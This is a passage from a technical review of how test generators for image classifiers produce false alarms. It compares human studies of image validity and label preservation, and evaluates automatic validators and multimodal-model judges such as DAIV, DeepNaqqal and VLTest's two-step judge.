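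If 6.6 percent of the images broke the precondition and 16.3 percent caused failures, up to 40 percent of the failures could be false alarms. The possible share is much smaller for some features. Background changes made the driving network break a rule against steering left in about 90 percent of tests, but only about 10 percent of the images broke the precondition, so false alarms could make up at most about a ninth of those failures.

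The colour results are the most informative. The driving network wrongly accelerated in 39.7 percent of tests in which the editor turned the vehicle ahead green, compared with 11.3 percent for blue. Because the same editor made both changes, traces of editing alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Such traces could explain more of the background failures, because the network was trained with a driving simulator and an edited background may look unlike anything in that simulator.

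Features can also change together in text-guided edits. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that even a small edit can bring unrequested changes, because the prompt doesn't specify which features depend on each other and the model instead follows the correlations in its training data.

An edit can also fail to make the requested change. Alavi used an older editor, based on Stable Diffusion, to replace the backgrounds of photographs, and had a vision-language model approve the results. The edits damaged the main object in at most 0.3 percent of cases, but only 14 to 43 percent of the approved edits switched the background to the other kind. If the background hasn't changed, a classifier that relies on it will pass the test. SeFaR's 93.4 percent doesn't cover this failure, because it measures only whether the precondition survived.

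Alavi's experiments also control for the effect of editing itself. The method compares how much an edit moves the classifier's score with the effect of an edit that should make no difference. When the comparison edit was a minor pixel change, the method wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. It flagged none when the comparison edit was a placebo edit of the same type.

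## How often generated images are valid and keep their label

Researchers often judge generated images themselves, as Mozumder and colleagues did when they checked random samples from their own method. Two larger studies asked outside people to label the images. Riccio and Tonella's study covered 1,080 failing images from five generators, and Maryam and colleagues' study covered about 1,800 images from three kinds of generative model. In both studies, people found most of the images valid, but a large share of the valid ones no longer showed the expected class.

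### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella tested DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, DeepJanus and the method by Dunn and colleagues that alters a generator's layers. They adapted some tools so that all five could test the same classifiers. They changed DeepXplore to search for errors in one network instead of disagreements between several, and changed SINVAD to use BigGAN instead of an autoencoder for ImageNet. They left DeepJanus, which works on drawings, out of the ImageNet test.

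The expected label was 5 for every digit and house-number test and "pizza" for every ImageNet test. Each tool supplied 100 failing images for the digit collection, 100 for the house-number collection and 20 for ImageNet.

The 220 assessors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each assessor judged about ten images from a mixture of generators, and each image went to two assessors. The researchers accepted only people with an approval rate above 95 percent who also labelled an obvious test image correctly. For digits, people chose one of the ten digits or answered that the image was not a digit. For ImageNet, they chose among "pizza", the classifier's output, another real-world object, and no real-world object.

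An image counted as valid if both people assigned it a class, and as invalid if both rejected it. An image that one person read as a 4 and the other as a 9 therefore still counted as valid. This rule is looser than the researchers' own definition, which requires that a person can label the image confidently. *XMutant* (2025), which describes a newer test generator, also counts an image as valid if it is labeled as any digit, and checks separately whether that digit matches the intended label.

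The published percentages leave out images on which the two people disagreed about validity. This table gives counts instead, with the last column calculated from the percentages:

| Images | Generator | Failing images | Assessors agreed on validity | Valid | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | DeepXplore | 100 | 93 | 75 | 69 |
| MNIST digits | DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| MNIST digits | SINVAD | 100 | 96 | 96 | 56 |
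| MNIST digits | Dunn and colleagues' method | 100 | 94 | 93 | 50 |
| MNIST digits | DeepJanus | 100 | 96 | 96 | 89 |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 100 | 68 | 52 | 41 |
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 100 | 73 | 70 | 35 |
| House numbers | SINVAD | 100 | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| House numbers | Dunn and colleagues' method | 100 | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| House numbers | DeepJanus | 100 | 76 | 46 | 4 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 20 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
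| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 20 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| ImageNet | Dunn and colleagues' method | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

SINVAD's house numbers show the widest gap between validity and label preservation. The assessors agreed on 74 of the 100 images and found 67 of those valid, which gives the published validity rate of 90 percent. But only 6 of the 67, or 9 percent, still showed a 5, and the rest were convincing house numbers with the wrong digit. Even if all 26 disputed images were true failures, two thirds of SINVAD's apparent failures would be false alarms.

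Careless answers can't explain the MNIST results, although they could in principle produce this pattern. Someone who picks one of the eleven options at random will choose a digit ten times out of eleven, which makes the image look valid, but the expected digit only once. However, the surveys mixed images from all the tools, and the same pool of people recognised the expected 5 in 98 of DLFuzz's 100 digits but in only 56 of SINVAD's.

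For house numbers, it is harder to tell how much of the loss the generators caused. The pictures are small, often blurred, and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so some of the seeds may have been hard to read before any tool altered them. People disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter to a third of the generated images, whichever tool had made them. DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly, yet half of its valid house numbers no longer counted as a 5. The researchers didn't measure how often people recognised the digit in the unaltered seeds, so these figures have no baseline.

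### What went wrong in each tool

Riccio and Tonella attribute some of the invalid images to DeepXplore's lighting effect, which turned some seeds almost completely white or black. DLFuzz produced the highest share of valid images overall, but its images differed least from the seeds.

SINVAD didn't keep the values inside the generative model within the range seen in training, which the researchers think explains its poor results on house numbers and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the assessors agreed on only ten of its 20 images and rejected four of those ten. The rejected images combined familiar textures and shapes into something people could not recognise as an object.

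DeepJanus did well on MNIST, where drawing digits as pen strokes suits the images. Its drawings of house numbers kept the outline of the digit but were in black and white. People still recognised a digit in 46 of them, but only 4 showed the expected digit.

In Dunn and colleagues' own human study of their method, about 80 percent of the altered ImageNet pictures from accepted seeds kept their label. In Riccio and Tonella's study of the method, all 20 ImageNet images kept it, though 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 86 percent. Pizza is also easier to recognise than a breed of dog, and the survey listed it as one of only four possible answers. On digits, where the method used a much simpler generator than BigGAN, only about half of the valid images kept their label. The method's good ImageNet results therefore don't carry over to every generator.

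The study remains influential despite its narrow choice of classes. In 2026, Maryam and colleagues used its human answers to train and evaluate DeepNaqqal, which automatically checks whether images are valid.

### Three generative models on five tasks

In the second study, Maryam and colleagues compared an autoencoder, an adversarial network and a diffusion model by running the same genetic algorithm with each. The five tasks were MNIST digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs, and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza".

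Two assessors from a pool of 364 judged each failing image, again on Mechanical Turk and with similar reliability checks. The ImageNet survey was harder than the one in the earlier study. It offered eleven answers: the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier most often output for the task, another real-world object, and no real-world object.

These are the results for the larger of the two starting steps. The last column divides the images that kept their label by all apparent failures:

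| Images | Generative model | Apparent failures | Valid | Label kept | True failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Autoencoder | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
| MNIST digits | Adversarial network | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| MNIST digits | Diffusion model | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | Autoencoder | 66 | 26 | 8 | 12% |
| House numbers | Adversarial network | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| House numbers | Diffusion model | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
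| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial network | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion model | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| ImageNet, "teddy bear" | Autoencoder | 14 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| ImageNet, "teddy bear" | Adversarial network | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
| ImageNet, "teddy bear" | Diffusion model | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| ImageNet, "pizza" | Autoencoder | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
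| ImageNet, "pizza" | Adversarial network | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| ImageNet, "pizza" | Diffusion model | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

The share of apparent failures that were true failures ranged from 4 to 86 percent, and both extremes came from the same type of model. Across all 15 combinations, 363 of the 1,104 apparent failures (about a third) were true failures.

Ranking the generators by apparent failures would put some of them in the wrong order. On house numbers, the diffusion model had the most apparent failures but the fewest true ones, while the adversarial network had nearly four times as many true failures from fewer apparent ones. Percentages can also mislead when a generator has few usable seeds. On "teddy bear", the autoencoder had the highest share of true failures, at 64 percent, but this was only 9 images, compared with 46 from the diffusion model.

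On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model found 37 true failures, about seven times as many as the 5 found by the adversarial network. The paper's text gives the advantage as 32 times, but 32 seems to be the difference between the two counts.

The two studies calculate validity differently. Maryam and colleagues divide the number of valid images by the number of all apparent failures, so images whose validity the assessors disputed don't count as valid. Riccio and Tonella exclude disputed images from the total. Under Maryam and colleagues' stricter calculation, 67 percent of SINVAD's house-number images would be valid instead of 90 percent. Some disputed images may be fair tests, so the stricter calculation can understate the number of true failures.

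People did not check the seeds either. The 2020 study by Dunn and colleagues showed that a classifier can give a seed the requested label even when people don't see that class in it. So some images that seem to have lost their label during the search may never have shown the requested class. This is less of a concern for the autoencoder, whose seeds come from labelled images.

The studies also don't measure how often the classifier's output matched what people saw. The classifier may have been wrong about some of the images that had lost their label, so the number of true failures may not include all its errors.

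### Smaller steps and newer classifiers

Maryam and colleagues repeated every search with a starting step ten times smaller and found no clear evidence that larger steps harmed validity or label preservation. Their counts, added together, broadly support this. With the small step, 271 of 715 apparent failures (38 percent) were true failures, compared with 33 percent for the large step. Among valid images alone, 55 percent kept their label with the small step and 53 percent with the large step.

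The diffusion model on house numbers is a clear exception. At the small step, 15 of its 66 apparent failures were true, compared with 4 of 95 at the large step. The small step therefore produced almost four times as many true failures, even though it appeared less successful. On "teddy bear", the large step produced more true failures, 46 compared with 39. The two settings also differ less than their names suggest, because the algorithm doubles its step whenever it stalls. After four stalled rounds, the small step is 16 times its starting size and exceeds the large one.

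The classifiers in these studies are old. Riccio and Tonella used LeNet for digits and VGG16 for ImageNet, and Maryam and colleagues used VGG19. Weissl and colleagues tested more recent ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer, when they compared HyNeA with Mimicry and the genetic algorithm.

The genetic algorithm's images came from "pizza" and "teddy bear", the two classes for which people in the 2024 study confirmed about two thirds of the apparent failures. The newer study's lower figure of 46 percent might mean that newer classifiers are harder to fool without changing the picture's content, but it rests on only four images. The two figures were also measured differently: the newer one is the average share of people who confirmed the label, while the 2024 one is based on the joint verdict of two assessors.

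HyNeA's figure of 79 percent may be somewhat too high. The ten classes included three kinds of shark, two kinds of ray, and cocks and hens. On ImageNet, every HyNeA test changed the output from the classifier's first choice to its original second choice, which would often be a similar animal. An assessor asked whether a shark was a tiger shark might well have said yes whether it was a tiger shark or another kind. Agreement between assessors was only fair, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. "Unsure" answers were rare, though, at 2.5 percent for HyNeA and 7.5 percent for each of the other tools.

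### Why searches often end where people change their answer

Labels are probably lost because the classifier and a person change their answers at nearly the same point. For example, suppose a series of images numbered 0 to 100 gradually turns a 9 into a 4. People read a 9 up to image 45, hesitate until image 60, and read a 4 from there on. A poor classifier might switch to 4 at image 20. The search stops there and returns an obvious 9, which is a true failure. An accurate classifier might switch at image 50, where people hesitate. If the search jumps from image 45 to image 65, it returns an obvious 4, so the original label no longer applies.

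If a classifier is accurate, the series contains few images that it gets wrong but people label with confidence. The search cannot select for these images because it only checks whether the classifier's output has changed. When the classifier and people agree on almost every image, a change in output often means that the digit really has changed.

The most direct test is Riccio and Tonella's earlier experiment with DeepJanus, which used two digit-recognition networks with the same design and training data that differed only in learning rate. People recognised the seed's digit less often in the images that fooled the better network than in those that fooled the weaker one, and were less sure when they did recognise it. On a scale from −2 (not at all confident) to 2 (very confident), their average confidence was 0.46 for the better network's images and 1.52 for the weaker network's.

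In a second survey, pairs of people compared an image that one network had misclassified with an image that the other had misclassified. Both people found the weaker network's image easier to read in 77 cases and the better network's in 4, and they disagreed in 19. This is good evidence that the better network's errors were closer to the point where people become unsure, although the survey covered only one pair of digit networks.

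DLFuzz kept nearly every label on MNIST, while SINVAD lost many against the same classifier. DLFuzz can add faint noise patterns that never occur in handwriting, and these can change an ordinary network's output long before people would see a different digit. SINVAD's images mostly look like real handwriting, and the classifier and people nearly always agree on such images. The classifier's boundary between digits is therefore likely to be close to people's boundary when a search stays among realistic images, and further from it when a search adds noise. HyNeA's relatively high figure may have a similar cause, since it follows the classifier's gradient and penalises changes to the pixels, but its human study didn't test this.

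Comparing the five tasks in the 2024 study gives weaker support. If accuracy were all that mattered, the share of true failures should rise as the classifiers get worse:

| Images | Classifier's accuracy | True failures, all three models together |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.46% | 32% |
| House numbers | 95.20% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.38% | 24% |
| ImageNet, "teddy bear" | 75.00% | 42% |
| ImageNet, "pizza" | 75.00% | 62% |

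The figures rise from house numbers to ImageNet, but MNIST doesn't fit this pattern, and the same ImageNet classifier gave quite different results for teddy bears and pizza. On CIFAR-10, changing the generative model while keeping the same classifier moved the share from 7 to 43 percent. The results clearly also depend on how well the generator draws the class and how easily people recognise it. Close boundaries also can't explain the many images in which people saw no digit or object.

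In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment to find out why people sometimes see different things in the same picture. They used a diffusion model to generate images of digits that either left one classifier undecided between two labels or led two classifiers to confidently assign different ones. After excluding 154 of 400 participants for failing attention checks, they had 116,715 answers about 19,943 images.

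People gave conflicting answers for more than half of the images. Ordinary MNIST digits caused almost no such disagreement in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues. For close to 80 percent of the generated images, at least four fifths of the answers named one or both of the digits the researchers had aimed for. People had to choose a digit even when an image was illegible, so some of the conflict could come from guessing, but guesses would have spread over all ten digits instead of concentrating on those two.

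Each image received about six answers on average, and one mistaken answer is enough to create a conflict, so the share of truly ambiguous images is probably lower than it appears. The experiment still supports the idea that images near a classifier's decision boundary are often near a human decision boundary too.

The match is much weaker for individual images. Wei and colleagues compared how uncertain a network called VGG was about each image with how much people disagreed about it. The rank correlation, which is 0 if the two orderings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical, was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after they trained the network further on people's answers. The first figure may be low partly because the researchers chose only images near a boundary, which leaves less variation to compare. Still, the network had learned little from ordinary labels about which of these images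 people would find ambiguous. A search that ends near the classifier's boundary can therefore return a digit that everyone reads correctly or one that people disagree about, and the classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to which kind it has returned.

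## Automatic checks on generated images

A validator is a program that accepts or rejects generated images, so that people don't have to look at every one. Testers can run it after a search to filter the failures, or during the search to steer it away from unrecognisable images. Most validators compare an image with the classifier's training images. Newer ones learn from human answers or use a general-purpose model that can interpret images.

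### Measuring how well an image can be rebuilt

An autoencoder trained only on handwritten digits can rebuild a new digit accurately but makes a poor copy of a shoe. The validators DAIV and SelfOracle rely on this difference, and both use an autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier under test.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced DAIV, short for distribution-aware input validation. For every pixel, its decoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ instead of a single value. DAIV scores an image by how probable its actual pixel values xᵢ are under these distributions. If the distributions are normal, the logarithm of that probability is, apart from a constant,

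−Σ [(xᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ],

where Σ adds up the terms for all pixels.

To choose the lowest acceptable score, the tester needs an anomaly set, a collection of images that are clearly invalid for the task. DAIV's developers used pictures of clothing for the digit task and CIFAR-10 photographs for the house-number task. The program tries many thresholds on the valid and invalid images and keeps the one with the highest F-measure,

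F = 2PR / (P + R).

The F-measure combines precision (P), the share of accepted images that are valid, and recall (R), the share of valid images that the program accepts. With the best thresholds, it was 0.99 for digits and 0.94 for house numbers. These figures are weak evidence about generated images, because telling a digit from a shirt is much easier than telling a readable digit from an unreadable one. The developers warn that an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 can give house numbers higher scores than CIFAR-10 photographs.

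SelfOracle, which *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced for self-driving cars, needs no anomaly set. It measures the reconstruction error e, the mean squared difference between the pixels of the image and its copy. The program collects these errors for ordinary images and fits a Gamma distribution to them, with the density

β^α · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe) / Γ(α).

The number α controls the shape of the curve, β controls how far it stretches, and Γ is the gamma function. The program finds the α and β that make the observed errors most probable. The tester then picks a false-alarm rate, and the program sets the threshold so that the area under the curve beyond the threshold equals that rate.

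Suppose the fitted curve has α = 4 and an average error of 0.01. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent puts the threshold at about 0.025, and a rate of 0.01 percent puts it at about 0.040. The false-alarm rate controls how many ordinary images SelfOracle rejects, but not how many invalid images it accepts.

### Accuracy when most images are valid

Riccio and Tonella ran both validators on the failing images that people had judged in their study, using a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent for SelfOracle. They report an average accuracy of 78 percent and say this matches human judgement well. A program that accepted every image would score about 88 percent, averaged the same way, because people judged most of the images valid.

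The published counts, added up over the test generators, show the problem more clearly:

| Images | Validator | Invalid images rejected | Valid images rejected | Accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | DAIV | 0 of 19 | 138 of 459 | 67% | 96% |
| MNIST digits | SelfOracle | 0 of 19 | 60 of 459 | 83% | 96% |
| House numbers | DAIV | 40 of 70 | 78 of 296 | 70% | 81% |
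| House numbers | SelfOracle | 29 of 70 | 47 of 296 | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | DAIV | 0 of 6 | 0 of 64 | 91% | 91% |
| ImageNet | SelfOracle | 0 of 6 | 0 of 64 | 91% | 91% |

On MNIST, neither validator rejected any of the images that people found invalid, but both rejected many readable digits. On ImageNet, they accepted everything.

The house-number results look better mainly because the validators rejected DeepJanus's black-and-white drawings, which account for most of the correct rejections. DAIV rejected all 76 drawings and SelfOracle rejected 75, including the 46 that people had found valid, because the style was unfamiliar. Apart from the DeepJanus images, SelfOracle rejected none of the 40 invalid house numbers.

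The digit results have a similar cause. MNIST digits have a black background, so the autoencoder learns to predict one. Suppose DAIV's decoder predicts a value of 0 for a background pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a test generator raises that pixel to 0.2, the logarithm of the score falls by 0.2² / (2 × 0.05²) = 8. Faint noise of this size on 500 such pixels lowers it by 4,000, although the digit is just as easy to read. DAIV rejected 59 of DLFuzz's 99 digits in this study, while people had accepted all 99. The 2021 work that introduced DAIV had concluded that DLFuzz and similar tools produce many invalid images, but that conclusion was based on DAIV's own classifications.

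ImageNet causes the opposite error. Its photographs are so varied that an autoencoder trained on them learns to rebuild almost any texture or edge, and so can also rebuild SINVAD's meaningless combinations of familiar textures. Riccio and Tonella used photographs of celebrities as DAIV's anomaly set for this task, but the celebrity photographs' scores overlapped so heavily with those of ordinary ImageNet pictures that no threshold could separate the two.

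### DeepSVDD, multimodal models and DeepNaqqal

Maryam and colleagues compared these two validators with several others, including their own, DeepNaqqal. They used the human verdicts from Riccio and Tonella's study and collected new ones for a larger set of ImageNet images.

DeepSVDD (deep support vector data description) measures distance instead of reconstruction error. A neural network φ turns each image into a list of features, and training pulls the lists for ordinary images towards a common centre c. DeepSVDD accepts an image x if

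‖φ(x) − c‖ ≤ R.

The program sets the radius R so that at most 10 percent of the training images lie outside. The method works best if valid images form one compact group, but even ImageNet images of a single class can differ enough to form several groups.

A tester can also ask a multimodal model, which accepts images and text, whether an image is valid. Maryam and colleagues tried GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and the open model LLaVA. Their instructions defined validity for each task and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Adding labelled examples made the results worse, because the models tended to repeat those labels.

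DeepNaqqal learns directly from human verdicts. Its best version starts with the ImageNet classifier VGG16 and replaces the output layer with one that chooses between "valid" and "invalid". Training changes only the new layers. Because invalid examples are scarce, the program makes copies of images with small rotations, crops and colour changes until each combination of generator and verdict has a minimum number of images. It keeps a copy only if the classifier under test still misclassifies it, because the validator will be used on apparent failures.

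In the main comparison, the researchers trained DeepNaqqal on 70 percent of the images and tested all the validators on the rest. In a second experiment, they left out all images from one generator during training, tested on that generator, and repeated this for each generator. The table gives the share of images on which each validator matched the human verdict:

| Validator | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet | MNIST, unseen generators | House numbers, unseen generators | ImageNet, unseen generators |
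|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 0.980 | 0.859 | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.819 | 0.929 |
| DAIV | 0.677 | 0.701 | 0.947 | 0.670 | 0.703 | 0.939 |
| SelfOracle | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.939 | 0.830 | 0.762 | 0.928 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.684 | 0.826 | 0.795 | 0.887 |
| LLaVA | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.867 | 0.662 | 0.606 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o | 0.777 | 0.682 | 0.896 | 0.779 | 0.680 | 0.848 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.782 | 0.752 | 0.922 | 0.783 | 0.766 | 0.920 |
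| Accepting everything | 0.96 | 0.81 | about 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 | about 0.94 |

The published comparison does not include the last row. The row's figures for digits and house numbers follow from the human verdicts. Its ImageNet figures are DAIV's scores, which are also the scores for accepting everything, assuming DAIV accepted every image as it did in the earlier study.

In the main comparison, DeepNaqqal has the highest accuracy and is the only validator that beats accepting every image on all three tasks. The margins are small, though. The MNIST test set contained only about 143 digits, roughly six of them invalid, so accepting all of them would give about six errors. DeepNaqqal made about three on average. DeepSVDD's ImageNet score is hard to interpret because it rises from 0.684 to 0.887 in the second experiment, even though leaving out a generator doesn't affect how DeepSVDD is trained.

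On digits and house numbers, GPT-5.1 rejected so many valid images that it did worse than simply accepting every image. People had found all of DLFuzz's digits valid, but GPT-5.1 accepted only 26 percent of them. Maryam and colleagues suggest that such images are rare in the training data of multimodal models. The instructions may also have contributed, because they asked whether the image was a plausible example of the task's images. A model could reasonably answer that a noisy digit is not plausible, but that answer judges the image's realism rather than its validity.

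### Images from an unfamiliar generator

On unseen generators, DeepNaqqal's average accuracy is almost the same as that of accepting every image. The reason is clearest for MNIST, where DeepXplore produced 18 of the 19 invalid digits. When the researchers trained DeepNaqqal on some DeepXplore digits and tested it on others, it matched human judgments on 98.0 percent of them, compared with about 81 percent for accepting every image. When they left DeepXplore out of training, the training data contained only one invalid digit and altered copies of it, and accuracy on DeepXplore's images fell to 84.3 percent.

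On house numbers, DeepNaqqal could still recognise some new kinds of invalid image. When it had never seen images from DeepJanus or DeepXplore, its accuracy on them was 73.7 and 86.8 percent, while accepting every image would have scored 61 and 76 percent. But it rejected so many valid images from DLFuzz and SINVAD that its accuracy on those tools was about 11 and 8 points lower than if it had accepted every image.

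The validator DeepNaqqal works well when people have already judged similar images. A tester who adopts a new generator should first have people label a sample of its output, though a small sample may be enough. When DeepNaqqal was trained on a tenth of the data, roughly 30 human verdicts per task, its accuracy fell by 1.4 points on digits, 3.3 on house numbers and 2.8 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop would make it slightly less accurate than accepting every image, so testers should separately measure how many invalid images it catches and how many valid ones it rejects.

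### Valid images with the wrong label

Even a perfect validator would not solve the oracle problem, because it would accept a 9 that has turned into a clear 4. For example, among SINVAD's house-number images whose validity people agreed on, removing the invalid ones would raise the share of true failures only from 8 to 9 percent.

Validators are more useful for generators whose images are often unrecognisable. In the 2024 comparison of three generative models, a perfect validator would have raised the share of true failures at the larger step size from 33 to 53 percent, but nearly half of the images it kept would still have been false alarms. Riccio and Tonella recommend that test generators include a separate check on the label, which none of the validators in the table provides.

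### VLTest and its two-step judge

*VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, October 2026) describes a tool for testing vision-language models rather than image classifiers. The tool changes the picture, the question or both, and checks whether the expected answer still holds. In one example, the original question is about the colour of some donuts and the answer is "brown". After the tool alters the shading of the picture and rewords the question, the model under test answers "yellow".

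The tool records a candidate failure whenever the answer no longer matches the reference answers from the dataset. A judge, the multimodal model Llama-4-Maverick, then checks each candidate in two separate steps:

1. The judge receives the original picture and question, the reference answers, and the new picture and question. It decides whether the expected answer is still the same, has changed, or no longer exists because the input is invalid. It may also abstain.
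2. The judge also receives the answer from the model under test and decides whether it is correct for the new input.

The tool confirms a failure only if the expected answer is still the same and the model's answer is wrong. In the first step, the judge determines the right answer without receiving the model's answer, so it can't be influenced by it. In the second step, the judge can accept a different wording of the right answer.

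The judge confirmed 121,235 of 148,314 candidates, or 81.7 percent. It found that the expected answer had changed in 14.8 percent. Another 2.1 percent were invalid or led the judge to abstain, and in 1.4 percent the model had given a correct answer missing from the reference list. When the tool changed only the picture, the judge confirmed 86.3 to 91.6 percent of the candidates, depending on the task and model.

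These rates are much higher than the shares of true failures that people found in the studies of image classifiers, but the two can't be compared directly. VLTest removes doubtful images and questions before it runs the model. Without this filtering, the confirmation rate in a smaller experiment was 71.8 percent instead of 81.6. Also, the answer to a question about colour can stay the same through changes that would alter the class of a digit.

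Nine graduate students checked samples of the confirmed failures and agreed with 88.8 to 94.6 percent of them, depending on the task and type of failure. The samples were small, so the lowest figure has a 95 percent confidence interval from 74.5 to 96.6 percent. If people would agree with about 90 percent of all the confirmed failures, roughly 74 percent of all candidates are failures that both the judge and people would confirm. The students agreed with only 85 to 95 percent of a sample of the judge's rejections, so the judge also discards some real failures.

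Establishing the expected answer for a generated image is harder than comparing a model's output with that answer, which is nearly a solved problem. Before discussing their differences, the students agreed with each other less often about the expected answer than about whether the model's output was correct. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested a judge that had the correct answer and only had to compare a model's response with it. A human auditor accepted 718 of the judge's 719 decisions, although the auditor could see each decision before judging it.

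### Newer multimodal models as judges

Some models newer than GPT-5.1 are better at inspecting generated images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) compared models with people at finding flaws in AI-generated images. Gemini 3 Pro was about 84 percent accurate overall, Claude Opus 4.5 about 81 percent and GPT-5.2 about 70 percent. The best human result was about 73 percent. These results are encouraging, but finding flaws is a different task from judging validity, because a flawed image can still be valid.

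The results are less favourable when a model judges whether a generated image meets a request. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a Gemini model and human annotators agreed on 66.5 percent of 415 image judgements. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. In a small sample of outputs that the model accepted and people rejected, most were edits of an existing picture or video that had not stayed faithful to the original. Checking label preservation requires a similar comparison between a seed and its altered version.

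These experiments show that a judge's success on one kind of question doesn't reliably predict its success on another. Neither experiment repeats the DeepNaqqal comparison with a newer model, so they don't show how well current models would judge the same digits and house numbers.

### Whether a good judge makes the classifier redundant

A small classifier can still be useful when a multimodal model can label every generated image correctly, because the classifier can run on a cheap camera and the multimodal model is needed only as a judge during testing. Using the model as a judge is harder to justify when it is less accurate than the classifier, because many of the reported failures will then be labeling errors by the model.

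Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet pictures from 625 classes, allowing several labels per picture. By the new labels, GPT-4o was right on 82.4 percent and the best conventional classifier, EVA-02, on 90.0 percent. Suppose a tester uses GPT-4o to label these pictures from scratch and records a failure whenever EVA-02 disagrees. If their errors were independent, the two kinds of disagreement in which one model is right would be:

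- GPT-4o is right and EVA-02 is wrong on 0.824 × 0.100, or 8.2 percent of the pictures.
- EVA-02 is right and GPT-4o is wrong on 0.900 × 0.176, or 15.8 percent.

About two thirds of these reported failures would be false alarms. Errors shared by the judge and the classifier would raise that proportion, because they remove the same number of pictures from the false alarms and the real failures. A model newer than GPT-4o might be more accurate than the classifier under test, but the calculation applies to any judge that is less accurate.

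VLTest avoids part of this problem because its judge doesn't have to label the picture from scratch. The judge starts with an answer supplied by people and checks only whether a particular change has made it wrong. A model that can't name a dog's breed may still detect that only the grass behind the dog has changed, which is a good reason to give a judge the seed and its label whenever they exist. But Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this can also bias the judge towards accepting the old answer, and the students found cases where the answer had changed and the judge had missed it.

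A less accurate judge can also be useful if it makes different mistakes. The new ImageNet labels differ from the original ones on 1,894 pictures that show a single class. GPT-4o was right on 38.3 percent of these pictures and EVA-02 on 26.8 percent, probably because EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's labels, including their errors.

However, judges and classifiers share some mistakes. If both label a badly written 9 as a 4, the check will treat the label as changed and discard a real failure. If the image really has changed from a 9 to a 4 and the judge misses the change, the classifier's correct answer will be counted as a failure. Duan and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family than any of the models they tested, which should reduce the first kind of error but can't rule it out. Models from different developers can still make the same mistake. GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and SigLIP 2,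 from three different developers, all gave the label "scuba diver" to a picture that Kisel and colleagues show, whose correct labels are "T-shirt", "sunglasses" and "bubble".

### Leaving the doubtful images to people

A validator can also decide the easy cases and pass the rest to a person. *An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs* (Ghobari, 2024) presents HiL-TV, a tool that works this way. HiL-TV compares each altered image with its original using several measures of similarity, such as peak signal-to-noise ratio and Visual Information Fidelity, and selects the measures that best match human verdicts on a labelled sample. A small classifier uses these measures to decide whether the altered image is an acceptable version of the original. If its confidence is below a chosen limit, a person decides, and the classifier learns from the answer.

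Ghobari tested HiL-TV on photographs of power-grid equipment with simulated fog, rain and snow, and on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. HiL-TV was 96 percent accurate when people checked 20 percent of the power-grid images and 50 percent of the CIFAR-10 images. To reach 98 percent, they had to check 40 and 70 percent, respectively. If the 96 percent figure for CIFAR-10 counts the hand-checked half as correct, the program was right on about 92 percent of the images it decided alone. The amount of human work saved therefore varies a great deal between collections, and a tester can't know it without first labelling some images.

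Multimodal models can also help the people who check images. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to re-examine difficult ImageNet pictures on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels. The annotators saw the competing labels in random order, without knowing where each came from. In about half of the cases, they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own, although they had already labelled these pictures carefully once.

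## What failing images show about the classifier

Suppose a test generator returns 500 images on which a classifier that distinguishes castles from palaces appears to fail. A tester might conclude that the classifier can fail, that it has a particular fault such as relying on the sky, or that it will be wrong about a certain share of the photographs it receives in use. One true failure proves that the classifier can fail. To show a particular fault, the tester needs evidence that several failures have the same cause. The failure rate in use depends on how common the failing images are there, which a search for errors doesn't measure.

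### Why a search for errors cannot give a failure rate

Let P(x) be the probability that the next image the classifier receives in use is x. Its failure rate is

the sum of P(x) over all images x for which f(x) ≠ O(x).

A search finds some of the images in this sum but not their probabilities. The same 500 failing images could come from a classifier that fails on one photograph in ten or one in a million. For example, Maryam and colleagues' genetic algorithm made even a very accurate digit classifier appear to fail on nearly every seed.

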